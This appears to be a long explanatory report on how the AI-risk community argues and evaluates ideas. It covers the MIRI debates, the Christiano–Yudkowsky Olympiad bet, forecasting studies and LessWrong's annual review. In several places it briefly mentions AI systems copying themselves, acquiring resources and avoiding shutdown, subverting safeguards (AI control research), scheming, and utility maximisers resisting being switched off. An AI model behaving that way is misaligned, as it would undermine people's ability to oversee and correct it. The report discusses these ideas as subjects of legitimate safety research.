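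### What the debaters said afterwards

During the public discussion of his debate with Yudkowsky, Ngo agreed to stop asking whether Yudkowsky's theory was "powerful", and said he endorsed his latest comment more than his claims in the original debate. But he still could not tell whether consequentialism was a precise idea or just an evocative metaphor. Because he did not have the abstraction in his head as Yudkowsky did, he asked for impressive predictions made in advance as a second-best test. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong test because consequentialism was more like probability theory than like Newton's theory of gravity, and nobody judges probability theory by whether it predicted a new planet.

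By the end, Ngo doubted that more debate would help. In a passage that a reader quoted in the closing thread, he wrote that the two sides had different attitudes to high-level abstractions, which were hard to pin down, and that further argument would probably run into the same differences. He recommended trying to inhabit Yudkowsky's worldview well enough to rederive its conclusions.

Christiano also thought much of the difficulty came from moderate differences in how he and Yudkowsky think and a larger difference in how they communicate, rather than from the specific claims. He remained sceptical of Yudkowsky's way of thinking about the future and felt Yudkowsky was overselling it. Shah wrote that he does try to break his own proposals, but that he disagrees with Yudkowsky's diagnoses of what is wrong with them and usually doesn't ask him for a diagnosis.

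According to the log in MIRI's *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), Yudkowsky thought the deadlock arose because other people stayed optimistic by keeping their plans abstract. When asked how powerful a helpful AI would be, someone can imagine it designing nanotechnology, and when asked how safe it would be, they can imagine it giving a mathematician a hint. He thought that if they had to describe one system in detail, they would see that it could not be both that powerful and that safe.

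The debate did better at locating cruxes, though it missed at least one. When Shah summarised the first debate for his newsletter, he traced his relative optimism to three disagreements with Yudkowsky:

1. He thought there was a fair chance that measures such as having an AI state its plans without executing them would prevent extinction until AI was capable enough for a pivotal act.
2. He thought an AI's reasoning might turn out to aim at an acceptable goal without much work on alignment.
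3. He expected some coordination to avoid the riskiest projects.

Shah then wrote that he wished the debaters had spent more time on whether narrow AI could do better alignment research than humans, which he thought was a major crux. He expected AI's shallow rules of thumb to deepen gradually until they produced the sort of plans Yudkowsky feared, and he thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change.

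The exchanges also helped other readers. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, wrote a post on consequentialism and corrigibility partly in response to the first debate. An AI is corrigible, roughly, if it lets people correct it or shut it down. After reading some of the later dialogues, someone else reported being less sure what "corrigibility" meant, which is progress for a person who had been using the word without noticing that its meaning was unclear.

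### The Olympiad forecasts

It was surprisingly hard for Christiano and Yudkowsky to find something they could both predict and soon check. Yudkowsky named several events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within a four-year period at some point before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but he had trouble finding terms that would let Yudkowsky collect, because Yudkowsky would win only when the world seemed close to ending.

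Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students with six problems. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) sets out the terms. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the contest could win gold under its time limits. Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Christiano also gave less than a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which he defined as problem 6 with exceptions for certain combinations of topics. Yudkowsky made no forecast for the hardest problem.

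The search for terms had already led Christiano to change one estimate. In a note on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he explained that he had started below 4% for gold and raised his estimate after looking at real problems and medal thresholds. He realised that an AI would have four attempts, and that in some years a contestant can win gold by solving little more than the easier problems.

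*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that in July 2025, systems from the two companies each solved the first five problems and scored 35 out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. Google worked with the organisers. *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* says that OpenAI had three former medallists grade each proof. The prediction market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed it. Neither system solved problem 6, so that year's contest did not count against his lower forecast.

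Christiano had worked out in advance how much credit Yudkowsky would deserve if an AI won gold. With the forecasts taken as 8% for Christiano and 16% for Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky had given that outcome twice the probability, which is one bit of evidence in his favour. Anyone who had trusted the two men equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92 to 84 in Christiano's favour, or about an eighth of a bit.

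One bit is only a little evidence. Suppose a reader was 90% sure that Christiano's view of AI was better than Yudkowsky's, or odds of 9 to 1. The Olympiad result cuts the odds to 4.5 to 1, which leaves the reader 82% sure. The reader would need four such results, all favouring Yudkowsky, to prefer his view, but the two men had agreed on only one test.

The forecasts followed only partly from the two men's general views. A commenter objected that doubling the weight given to Yudkowsky's views was far too strong when neither man had put much effort into the question. Christiano largely agreed and moved the suggestion to a footnote. He described his own forecast as a test of an intuition about a field he had never worked in. A sudden advance in a neglected field is compatible with a soft takeoff, and Christiano said in advance that he would learn little from a gold medal about whether progress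 is continuous in areas where many people compete, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving.

He did expect to learn something about AI itself. A gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to about 50%. The first change also doubles the odds, and the second slightly more than doubles them. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* gave the result less weight, judging that the five solved problems had required nothing that existing models had not already shown.

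This outcome also surprised other forecasters. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave it a 2.3% probability and experts gave it 8.6%, almost the same as Christiano's estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks. If that holds more widely, a good record on questions like the Olympiad is little help in deciding whose estimate of catastrophe to trust.

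### Six months of argument

In January 2023, people discussing a review process for alignment posts on LessWrong turned to why researchers still disagreed about the basics. One commenter proposed that some researchers spend about six months working only on these disagreements, and suspected that nobody had tried anything on that scale. Shah replied that he had probably spent around six months debating them, though spread over many people. He thought the main bottleneck was finding approaches that would make progress.

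Another participant thought the field had already put fairly substantial effort into resolving its old disagreements. Citing the MIRI conversations, this person thought the effort had produced good work and changed many readers' minds, but not the minds of the people arguing. The participant also thought it quite possible that success would take 10 to 100 times as much work.

The commenter who had proposed the six months did not find the failures so far very informative, because nobody should expect two experts from very different schools of thought to agree after talking for about a week. The commenter had the impression that many researchers gave Yudkowsky and like-minded pessimists a 5% to 25% chance of being largely right, but found their arguments too vague to engage with productively. If so, the researchers' silence was a mistake, because even a 5% chance of being wrong about extinction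 justifies someone spending a lot of time on the arguments.

Someone else in the thread found the lack of agreement worrying because Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two rational people with the same prior probabilities cannot hold different current estimates if those estimates are common knowledge between them. But the theorem assumes shared priors, which seem to be missing here. Ngo had pointed to different attitudes to abstractions. Shah, asked what he would try next, said he would investigate which kinds of reasoning lead to the truth and under what conditions. He uses analogies to communicate ideas or suggest hypotheses but, unlike many others, doubts that they are direct evidence. People who disagree about whether analogies are evidence can exchange them for years without changing each other's minds.

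### Paying people to disagree carefully

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether better conditions would help. Critics of its 2022 tournament had complained that the superforecasters barely engaged with the arguments for AI risk, so in April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of them.

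The project lasted eight weeks, and the organisers paid participants by the hour. Participants argued on a private forum and met someone from the other side by video call every two weeks, usually with a moderator, to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. The sceptics also read background material and questioned outside experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

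Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, reported the results. The table gives each group's median answers.

| Question | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (at the start) | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same (at the end) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
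| AI causes extinction or another very bad outcome within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The groups barely converged on the main question, and some of the convergence did not come from their discussions. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their estimates because they had really changed their views, and four lowered theirs.

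Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the failure. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the best arguments on both sides, each group described its opponents' case much as the opponents did. But some participants still complained that the other side misunderstood them, and listing someone's arguments is a fairly weak test of understanding.

The study did more to identify where the two groups disagreed than to reduce their disagreement. Both groups thought that very capable AI was almost certain this century and that it could well do terrible harm in the long run. They disagreed about how soon AI would dominate and whether it would leave anyone alive. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the many species that humans have driven extinct. The worried group was also more willing to rely on theoretical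 arguments with several steps. Ngo and Yudkowsky similarly differed over how far to trust an abstraction.

The participants had less success in finding a test that would soon settle their disagreement. They and the organisers suggested about 250 questions that would have answers by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

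A calculation helps explain why the gap persists. An initial estimate of 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999, and 25% is odds of 1 to 3. Suppose both sides then see evidence that they agree is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming than if it is not. Each multiplies their odds by ten, so the sceptic moves to about 1% and the worried person to about 77%. They have responded to the evidence in the same way but are now much further apart in percentage points. They will converge only if they interpret new evidence differently, or if enough of it arrives to outweigh their starting points.

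The study probably overstates how often forum debaters would agree, since few forum threads have moderators, paid participants or people chosen for being collaborative. But it recruited people for holding very different views, and readers closer to the middle may be easier to persuade. It also lasted only two months and measured people's estimates, so an argument could have become clearer without changing the figures in the table.

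Researchers who can run an experiment together may have a better chance of ending a disagreement. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, asked 29 scholars about 13 projects in which rivals had jointly designed a study. The scholars rarely abandoned their original theories, though one thought both sides had perhaps moved a little towards the middle. The most common result was a deeper understanding of the problem. Another scholar said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". Everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a project, so the survey missed the collaborations that collapsed. The rivals could also collect data on their dispute within a few years, which is harder when the dispute is about what an AI more capable than any human would do.

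### Persuasion on Reddit

The number of replies in a chain may indicate how the argument is going. *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) studied ChangeMyView, a section of Reddit where people post an opinion, explain their reasons and invite others to change their mind. A poster who is persuaded awards the challenger a symbol called a delta and explains what changed. The main dataset had over 18,000 discussions, and for this part of the analysis Tan and colleagues used those with at least ten replies from challengers and at least one from the poster.

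Challengers who replied a few times in an exchange with the poster alone did better than those who replied once, but the success rate then fell sharply. Only about one in 3,000 challengers who made five replies won a delta, and none of the 129 who made six or more did.

Selection could also produce the pattern Tan and colleagues found, and they do not claim that long exchanges cause failure. Suppose 100 people post opinions. Half of them will never change their minds, and each reply has a 30% chance of persuading each of the others. The first reply persuades 15 people, or 15%. After five replies, about eight persuadable people are left along with all 50 stubborn ones, so the sixth reply persuades only 4% of those remaining. It is as persuasive as the first, but most of the people who could be persuaded already have been. So someone who has sent five replies without success has reason to expect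 little from a sixth, even if nothing was wrong with the first five.

This result applies best to ordinary comment threads, where people keep arguing only if they still disagree. It applies less well to the MIRI conversations, because the participants had agreed to talk at length before anyone knew how the discussion would go. The posters on ChangeMyView had also asked strangers to change their minds, often about something they had no professional stake in, whereas Yudkowsky had spent two decades on his view. The delta records only whether the poster was persuaded, so an exchange would count as a failure even if the two people eventually found the crux of their disagreement or many silent readers were persuaded.

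Two other findings may be more useful to people who argue about AI risk. Posters were more likely to change their minds when more people challenged them, but each additional challenger made less difference. The feature of a reply's wording that best predicted success was how much its vocabulary differed from the original post's. This fits the idea that people change their minds when they encounter a consideration they had not thought of, which is more likely to come from a new critic than from one who has already replied many times.

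### Stating the other side alone

The author of a long report usually has to present the opposing view without the opponent's help, and can easily get it wrong. When Shah wrote his newsletter summary, for example, he knew both sides well, had read the logs and took care to be fair, but Ngo and Yudkowsky still found several mistakes in the draft he sent them before publishing.

Shah attributed to Ngo the view that people would use narrow AI to save the world but not to destroy it. Ngo rejected this because he thought plenty of people would use it to destroy the world. Shah also wrote that Yudkowsky found it plausible, though unlikely, that narrow AI could do better alignment research than humans. Yudkowsky said it was not plausible at all. Shah had taken the word from the debate, where Yudkowsky called this one of the "more plausible" miracles, and had missed that Yudkowsky still considered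 it a miracle. Someone working alone from the same text could easily have made the same mistake and built a chapter on it.

Carlsmith had a similar problem when Soares had to point out the bias in the positive versions of his argument. Carlsmith could not easily have found this bias by thinking harder about the objection as he understood it.

Working alone has some advantages over debating, because a debate follows whatever the two people happen to ask each other. Yudkowsky objected when Shah called one line of reasoning his "main argument", because he had tailored those answers to Ngo's questions and would have stressed other things to someone else. An author working alone can choose the strongest version of the opposing case, address it in a sensible order and combine points from critics who have never spoken to each other. The author also avoids the differences in style that Christiano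 thought had caused so much of the trouble.

Working alone is therefore most reliable when the opponents have already written their arguments down clearly. The superforecasters and the worried researchers could describe each other's reasons accurately, and a careful author could probably have done the same from their written forecasts. Working alone is least reliable when the dispute depends on a concept that only one side fully understands, such as Yudkowsky's concept of consequentialism, because the author cannot ask what the other person means and may refute a different argument.

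Following Ngo's advice to inhabit Yudkowsky's worldview and derive its conclusions afresh would take one writer plenty of time. The writer could still ask Yudkowsky to check the result, as Shah did with his draft summary. Shah emailed the draft at 7:06 a.m. on 6 November and had corrections from both men by 10:00.

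## The LessWrong annual review: judging posts a year later

LessWrong's annual review is a much slower check than the one Shah's summary received. Every December, users begin reviewing posts from the previous calendar year, long after discussion of most of them has ended. They write new criticism and vote on which posts were most valuable.

### From nomination to the final vote

The review lasts about eight weeks, according to LessWrong. In the first two, users nominate posts by casting preliminary votes, and a post with two positive votes advances to the review phase. Over the next four weeks, users write reviews as comments under the posts. Any post with at least one review, favourable or not, reaches the final vote, which lasts two weeks. Raymond Arnold of the LessWrong team explained in *The 2023 LessWrong Review* (2024) that users can also nominate work from elsewhere on the internet,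 including PDFs. This allows long reports to compete with blog posts.

The final vote uses quadratic voting, in which each extra vote for the same post costs more than the one before. The first costs one point, the second costs two, and so on, so *n* votes cost

1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2 points

In an example from Ben Pace's *Quadratic voting for the 2018 Review* (2019), someone gives three posts 5, 8 and 1 votes, which take 15, 36 and 1 points. A ninth vote for the second post would take 9 more points, while a second vote for the third post would take only 2. Because each extra vote for a post takes more points than the last, the system encourages people to spread their votes according to how much they value each post. If every vote took the same number of points, people would do best to use all their points on their favourite. Votes against a post take as many points as votes for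 it.

Each voter gets 500 points. The current ballot offers votes of strength 1, 4 and 9, which use 1, 10 and 45 points, so a voter can give a vote of strength 9 to at most eleven posts. LessWrong weights each ballot by the power of the voter's strong vote, so the ballot of a user with 10,000 karma counts one and a half times as much as that of a user with 1,000.

The 50 highest-scoring posts go on permanent display, though the moderators reserve some right to make editorial judgements. *Announcing 'The LeastWrong' and review winner post pages* (kave, 2024) describes a page that sorts the winners of every year into six groups, including AI strategy and technical AI safety. The first three reviews also led to printed books.

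The last six reviews all opened between 1 and 5 December, so the review of posts from 2025 is due about now. No announcement seems to have appeared by 5 December 2026.

### The case for waiting

Arnold, who posts as Raemon, launched the first review in November 2019 with *The LessWrong 2018 Review*. Authors' rewards then came from votes, comments and citations, and he thought these favoured the wrong posts. Votes and comments pushed people towards whatever was controversial. A rigorous post often drew few comments because it left less to criticise, and because finding a fault in it or building on it took more work and knowledge. People also tended to forget a post once it left the front page.

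Arnold also wanted the review to improve the posts themselves. An author might publish rough thoughts and find two years later that they had become the best reference on a subject, and the review was meant to give that author a reason to tidy them up. He imagined a level of recognition above anything the site then offered, only for posts that people had scrutinised and the author had, in most cases, rewritten at least once. The printed book was part of the incentive, since an author cannot easily fix a mistake on paper. The team offered $2,000 in prizes for the best posts and up to $2,000 for the best reviews.

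RobertM, who describes himself as one of the team members more sceptical of the review, made a different case for it in December 2025, under the heading *Are we full of bullshit?*. Mathematicians can check proofs, and physicists can often run an experiment that rules out a theory. Most of what people write on LessWrong can't be tested in either way. Even when they can run machine learning experiments, it is unclear how much the results bear on whether AI will kill everyone. He thought the site therefore needed a way to re-examine posts after the excitement had worn off.

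### How many posts get through

For the review of posts from 2024, which ended in February 2026, the numbers at each stage were as follows.

| Stage | Posts | Share of previous stage | Share of all posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2024 | 4,826 | – | 100% |
| Nominated | 671 | 14% | 14% |
| Reviewed, with a positive vote total | 196 | 29% | 4.1% |
| Selected | 50 | 26% | 1.0% |

Nomination is the first stage of the review, and it removes the most posts with the least thought. About 86% of posts drop out because nobody nominates them, and under the guidance for nominators, a rough vote from memory is enough. A post can therefore be eliminated without anyone rereading it or finding a mistake in it.

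The first review was much smaller. It considered about 1,500 posts from 2018, and 75 reached the vote. In *2018 Review: Voting Results!* (2020), Pace reported that 59 of the 430 eligible users voted and that 39 people wrote 120 reviews. For 2024, 363 people voted and 94 wrote reviews. The number of posts published roughly tripled between the two reviews and the number of voters grew sixfold, but the number of reviewers grew only about 2.4-fold. Voting is also much quicker than reviewing. Before the first vote, Pace thought he could fill in a ballot of 75 posts in about 20 minutes. Arnold needed about two hours and found it hard work.

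Most of the 2024 voters cast only a few votes, and just 135 cast six or more. Someone who has read a handful of the posts cannot sensibly spend 500 points, so people who read a lot of LessWrong have more influence even before the site weights ballots by karma.

### What a high score means

Arnold originally wanted voters to judge separately whether posts had proved useful and whether they were "epistemically sound", meaning roughly that the reasoning was good. The team instead used a single vote, closely tied to which posts should go in the book. One person who had tried rating the posts on two scales reported giving nearly the same mark on both, with a few exceptions. Those exceptions matter most for refining arguments, because they include influential posts with bad reasoning.

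Under the current instructions, voters judge how important a post was as an intellectual contribution, so a post can deserve a high score for starting a productive discussion even if its argument failed. The 2018 winners included posts by Yudkowsky, Christiano and Shah, who later disagreed with one another at length in the MIRI conversations. Readers had good reason to value all of these posts, but could not have accepted everything in them.

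Some voters were judging the author rather than the post. "Affordance Widths" finished the 2018 vote on −140. Arnold thought the post's model was basically true, though not good enough for the book of the site's best work, and attributed the score to people who did not want its author included. In the discussion that includes *Bounty offered for Analysis of the Results*, he worried that the vote had felt more like a ranking by prestige than by truth or usefulness, though he thought the two rankings mostly coincided. He later recalled in *The 2023 LessWrong Review* that the team had deliberately hidden authors' names for that first vote, but enough voters evidently knew whose post it was. Later reviews moved away from hiding names.

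The 2018 scores were also noisy. The median post had 17 voters, and a change of 10 to 15 in its score could move it about ten places. One voter used 465 of their 500 points on a single vote of −30 against Ngo's "Realism about Rationality", which was enough to push it down 20 places or more. Another voter, who had a post in the contest, admitted to subtracting two from every vote, having worked out that the easiest way to help their own post was to mark the others down slightly. Pace thought the ranking was accurate to within about ten places, which would be enough to separate the best-liked posts from the rest but not the 20th from the 28th.

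### Early votes and late votes

A year's delay might at least free people from the influence of a post's first few votes. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor measured that influence in an experiment on a news-sharing site, published in 2013 as *Social Influence Bias*. They gave randomly chosen comments one upvote as soon as the comments appeared. The first reader was then 32% more likely to upvote the comment than the first reader of an untreated one, and its final score was 25% higher on average. When the researchers gave a downvote instead, it had no lasting effect on the average score, because later readers tended to correct it.

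A year later, LessWrong voters may have forgotten how exciting a post seemed, but they can vote only on posts they have come across, and early karma affects which posts they see. Suppose one of two equally good posts gets a lucky early vote, stays on the front page longer and gets 400 readers instead of 100. Suppose also that each reader has a 2% chance of nominating the post a year later and a 0.5% chance of reviewing it. A post needs two nominations and one review to reach the final vote.

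| | 400 readers | 100 readers |
|---|---|---|
| At least two nominations | 99.7% | 60% |
| At least one review | 87% | 39% |
| Both | 86% | 24% |

The lucky post is more than three times as likely to reach the final vote, even though nobody in the example looked at its karma or copied anyone else's opinion. These numbers are invented, and early support would rarely quadruple a real post's readership. But any gap in readership affects both stages, and waiting a year does not close it.

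The 2018 results suggest that the review vote was partly independent of karma. The post with the most karma that year, "Arbital Postmortem", did not feature in the review. Among the posts that reached the vote, the correlation between karma and review score was 0.355, or 0.425 without "Affordance Widths". A correlation of 0.355 means that karma accounts for about 13% of the variation in review scores. The correlation would probably be stronger across all of the year's posts, since most posts with little karma never reached the vote.

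One reader who plotted the figures saw a fairly steady relationship up to about 150 karma and none above that. The reader took this as weak evidence of herding, meaning that popular posts gained votes just because they were popular. Someone else pointed out that until June 2018 every vote counted at the user's full strength, which could have inflated the top scores without any herding.

The review can also create some herding. For half of the voting period, the first ballot mistakenly listed posts from least to most nominated, and the 15 or so posts at the top attracted 15–30% more voters than the others. The team now avoids updating the nomination results continuously, to discourage strategic voting, but publishes them partway through. People casting final votes on the posts of 2024 could see a ranked list of the top 50, much as the first reader in the 2013 experiment could see somebody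 else's upvote.

### Whether anyone fixes the posts

The first review had some of the effect Arnold hoped for. Pace wrote in January 2020 that many authors had updated their posts with new thinking or clearer explanations. A month later, Arnold knew of at least four people who had edited a post for the review. Two of the four, including Arnold, worked on LessWrong. More authors reviewed their own posts, saying in a comment what they now thought. Arnold had no strong sense that the review had settled any debate.

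Alex Turner rewrote one of his alignment posts from 2019 during the review. The post described mathematical results suggesting that gaining power is useful for most goals in a wide class of simplified decision problems. This is a formal version of the instrumental convergence claim that Thorstad wanted Carlsmith to defend. Turner announced the new version on 23 December 2020. The announcement got 35 points and no comments, though readers may have responded to the rewrite under the post itself.

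In a 2019 post, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one group could gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world even if AI improved gradually. In January 2021 he published a review of his own post, in which he wrote that one of its key arguments had an important flaw. He recommended leaving the post out of that year's selection and offered an improved version. The annual review gave him an occasion to explain the flaw in public, though he had already noticed it within months of publishing the original. His correction got 85 points and 16 comments.

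Authors have since had a financial reason to review their own posts too. *First round of review prizes for this year*, which covers posts from 2022, lists ten prizes of $50 to $200. At least five went to authors who had reviewed their own work, including Buck Shlegeris on a method for testing explanations of what neural networks compute, and janus on a well-known post that treats language models as simulators. A self-review helps anyone who reaches it, but it is a comment and may leave the post itself unchanged.

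In the 2020 discussion of the first review, one user preferred authors to leave the original post unchanged and link to a new version, because old comments make less sense once the text they criticise is gone. Arnold replied that the team could mark an edit as a major revision, which lets readers choose between versions from a menu and adds a small icon to comments made on an earlier one. This solves most of the problem, but at the time only administrators could use the feature.

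The call for *deeper reviews for the top 15 of the 2024 Review* said that the annual review would ideally lead authors to fix notable errors. In practice, people often disagree about what counts as an error and how bad it is, so the team displays the disagreement. If a critical review reaches 10 karma, its first line appears wherever the site promotes the post. For example, the site showed John Wentworth's objection alongside a leading candidate in the review of 2023, a post on AI control, which is research on keeping AI systems safe even if they try to subvert the safeguards. Someone skimming the list of winners therefore learns that a serious critic disagrees, without searching the comments. But one line is very little space for an objection to a research programme, and the critic gets it only if enough voters like the review.

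### Incentives for critics

The rules also discourage some criticism. A post needs a review to reach the final vote, and a hostile review counts. If a bad post has no reviews in the last week of the discussion phase, a critic who explains what is wrong with it puts it on the ballot, when keeping quiet might have let it drop out. A new review also brings the post back to the front page, where people who liked it may see it and vote for it. One user suggested labelling hostile reviews as critical and not counting them towards the requirement. The user said the alternative was to "lie in ambush" until somebody else wrote a favourable review.

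Another user thought the review was the wrong design for catching falsehoods because it looks for posts that have lasted instead of trying to refute popular ones. The user proposed an anti-review to find posts that everybody loved and that turned out to be false or hopelessly confused, but admitted it would be socially unpleasant. Someone replied that anyone can already do this by comparing the most upvoted posts with the review's results. That comparison would identify posts people had stopped caring about, but readers would need written reviews to know which were false, which were out of date, and which were correct but now too familiar to seem worth a vote.

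Evidence is mixed on whether written reviews change minds. Pace said in 2020 that several had substantially changed his views on many topics. The organiser who announced the 2024 results singled out Zack Davis, whose reviews drew more disagreement than anyone else's. At least one of Davis's reviews had influenced the organiser's own vote, which "not many reviews accomplished".

### Carlsmith's six posts

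Joe Carlsmith won the review of 2024 and had six posts in the top 50. His winning post was probably "On green", from March 2024, which comes first in the selection that LessWrong displays. Midway through the review, the nominators ranked a post by Ryan Greenblatt first and one of Carlsmith's second, with four more of Carlsmith's further down.

"On green" takes its title from the card game Magic: The Gathering, in which green is the colour of nature. Carlsmith argues that people in the rationalist and effective altruist movements tend to miss the attitude green stands for, which includes respect for things as they are and joy in what people do not control. He also argues that work on AI safety needs some of this attitude. The essay does not list premises or end with a probability of catastrophe.

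Neither of his long reports on AI risk was eligible, because the power-seeking report dates from 2021 and "Scheming AIs" from 2023. His six places went to essays and other shorter writing. These results show that forum readers will still value a single author's sustained thinking a year later, including when it is more reflective than technical. But we can't tell from them whether the people who liked "On green" found fault with the six premises of the power-seeking report or thought its probabilities should change.

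### Two disputes over an alignment review

After the first review, in February 2020, Arnold suggested that alignment research might need a separate one, which could also cover work published outside the Alignment Forum. Shah did not want this. He divided the field, in terms he called uncharitable, into a "MIRI-rationalist" school and everyone else. The two schools disagreed about which problems mattered, how to publish, and what counted as good work, so he expected one side's ratings of the other's research to be a poor measure of its usefulness.

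Shah was mainly worried about newcomers. He imagined someone using such a ranking to choose between jobs at OpenAI, DeepMind and a university research centre. He had already met people who wanted to do his kind of research but had first absorbed the other school's objections to it. He thought people rarely switch from the first worldview they adopt and seldom hear the best case for both sides.

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher closer to the other school, found this very strange. She argued that if that school found something valuable in a DeepMind paper, drawing attention to it could only be good. Anything said in public might mislead a beginner, she said, and the remedy was to present counterarguments. She asked how Shah could be sure the ideas were wrong if he could not do that. Shah answered that he could and sometimes did, but that it took a long time. He had little objection to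 one school recommending the other's papers. He worried more about rankings and reviews, because no other public assessment of this work existed and beginners would treat whatever appeared first as authoritative.

Arnold compared the proposal to GiveWell, which ranks charities by its own standards whether or not the charities share them. He argued that evaluation from several points of view is part of how a field makes progress. Shah replied that charities ought to answer to donors, but research on existential risk ought to answer to reality, and he doubted that a vote on the Alignment Forum was a good substitute. He compared this to biologists deciding which physics papers journals should publish, though he granted that the comparison exaggerated the problem.

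Arnold and Shah agreed that much depended on who took part. Arnold's favourite option was to keep the review on the Forum and recruit people from every major research group. Shah would have supported a truly representative body but thought it would be very hard to assemble. He counted only one member of OpenAI's safety team of more than ten, and one person at DeepMind, as really part of the Forum. He thought the others would probably decide that a review was not worth their time. He said that giving each organisation a block of votes would not change that, but would give his and Ngo's votes a very large weight.

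The first vote gives Shah some support. When the team counted only Alignment Forum users, a technical post called "Are minimal circuits daemon-free?" rose into the overall top ten. Both groups of voters came from the same linked sites, and voters from outside those sites might have changed the ranking more. Pace had foreseen that many LessWrong users cannot tell good alignment posts from bad ones. He suggested that they could rely on the judgement of people they trusted, such as Christiano or Wei Dai. That is reasonable for an individual, but if 50 people defer to Christiano, their votes add little information beyond his own.

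The subject came up again in January 2023, when Arnold and others asked people to review alignment posts as a trial run for a proper process. Shah's objection was now about quality. He had often complained that alignment writing was confused or stated claims without arguing for them, but he thought reviewers could fix this only if they reasoned better than the authors. He expected them to repeat old disagreements about whether the work was worth doing and say little about the details, partly because typical commenters did not know enough machine learning to judge a technical paper.

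One commenter answered that reviewers need not make fewer mistakes than authors, as long as they make different ones. Shah accepted the correction but still did not expect reviewers to catch much. Someone also suggested splitting each review into two parts, one on whether the research matters and one on how well the author did it. Their impression was that academic referees generally cover both, whereas people on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum discuss the first a lot and the second little. Shah replied that academic review usually focuses mostly on the second.

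Arnold thought it self-defeating to say that the site was full of bad reasoning and also that nobody there could review it. Shah and his colleagues presumably believed they reasoned better than the writers who frustrated them, and the rules let them write the kind of review they wanted. If they found one school of thought hopeless, they could review work they respected. Arnold was also happy to publish a controversial post with a short note from a researcher who thought it was mistaken.

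Shah pointed out that he already reviewed work he respected, usually papers, and sent his comments to the authors privately. Making them public would take perhaps ten times as much effort, because he would have to write for readers with very different backgrounds and would hold himself to a higher standard. He still thought detailed reviews were valuable, because readers could learn from them whether a paper's evidence was stronger or weaker than it looked.

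That estimate helps explain why a public review attracts so little of the detailed criticism its organisers ask for. The Alignment Journal responded to this problem three years later by paying for such criticism. Kosoy continued to write reviews without pay, and the organiser who announced the 2024 results singled them out because they came from a distinct point of view and often covered posts that other reviewers had passed over.

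By the end of the 2023 exchange, Arnold thought that checking a post's details might be most useful soon after publication, and that a review two years later might be better for judging its wider importance. He still wanted somebody to have checked all the fiddly parts before the site treated a post as lasting work. He noted that a reviewer had already done this for some posts in a private Google document before anyone else could read them.

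## Finding the current state of an argument

A carefully checked post can still mislead a reader if the best answer to it is on another page. English contract law is scattered far more widely, across thousands of judgments, but a lawyer can usually find the current rule in an afternoon because publishers index the cases and mark the ones that later courts overruled. The law is fragmented but has good discoverability, meaning that people can easily find the current position. A long report puts a whole argument in one document, but this does little good if nobody hears of the report or if readers cannot tell whether its author still believes the argument.

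One argument about AI holds that a sufficiently capable AI will have coherent preferences, and that an AI with coherent preferences will pursue goals. People have worked on it for more than 15 years, mostly in scattered posts and comments.

### From pizza toppings to goals

The usual starting point is *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. They will pay a penny to swap a mushroom slice for pineapple, then swap the pineapple for onion and the onion for mushroom for free. They now have the slice they started with and one penny less. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy because another strategy, keeping the first slice, does strictly better.

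Uncertain choices can go wrong in the same way. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Let *u*(1) and *u*(5) be the value a person puts on $1 million and $5 million, and count nothing as zero. The two preferences then require

*u*(1) > 0.9 × *u*(5)

0.45 × *u*(5) > 0.5 × *u*(1)

Doubling the second line gives 0.9 × *u*(5) > *u*(1), which contradicts the first. Yudkowsky describes a game with a coin and a switch in which someone with these preferences pays a penny to move the switch and another penny to move it back.

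He concluded that anyone who avoids all such losses behaves as if they were maximising expected utility, which means giving every outcome a number, called its utility, and choosing the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. He expected a very capable AI to look like this to humans, who would be unlikely to catch it acting on circular preferences. Many readers then inferred that advanced AI would gather resources and resist being switched off, as the utility maximisers in thought experiments do.

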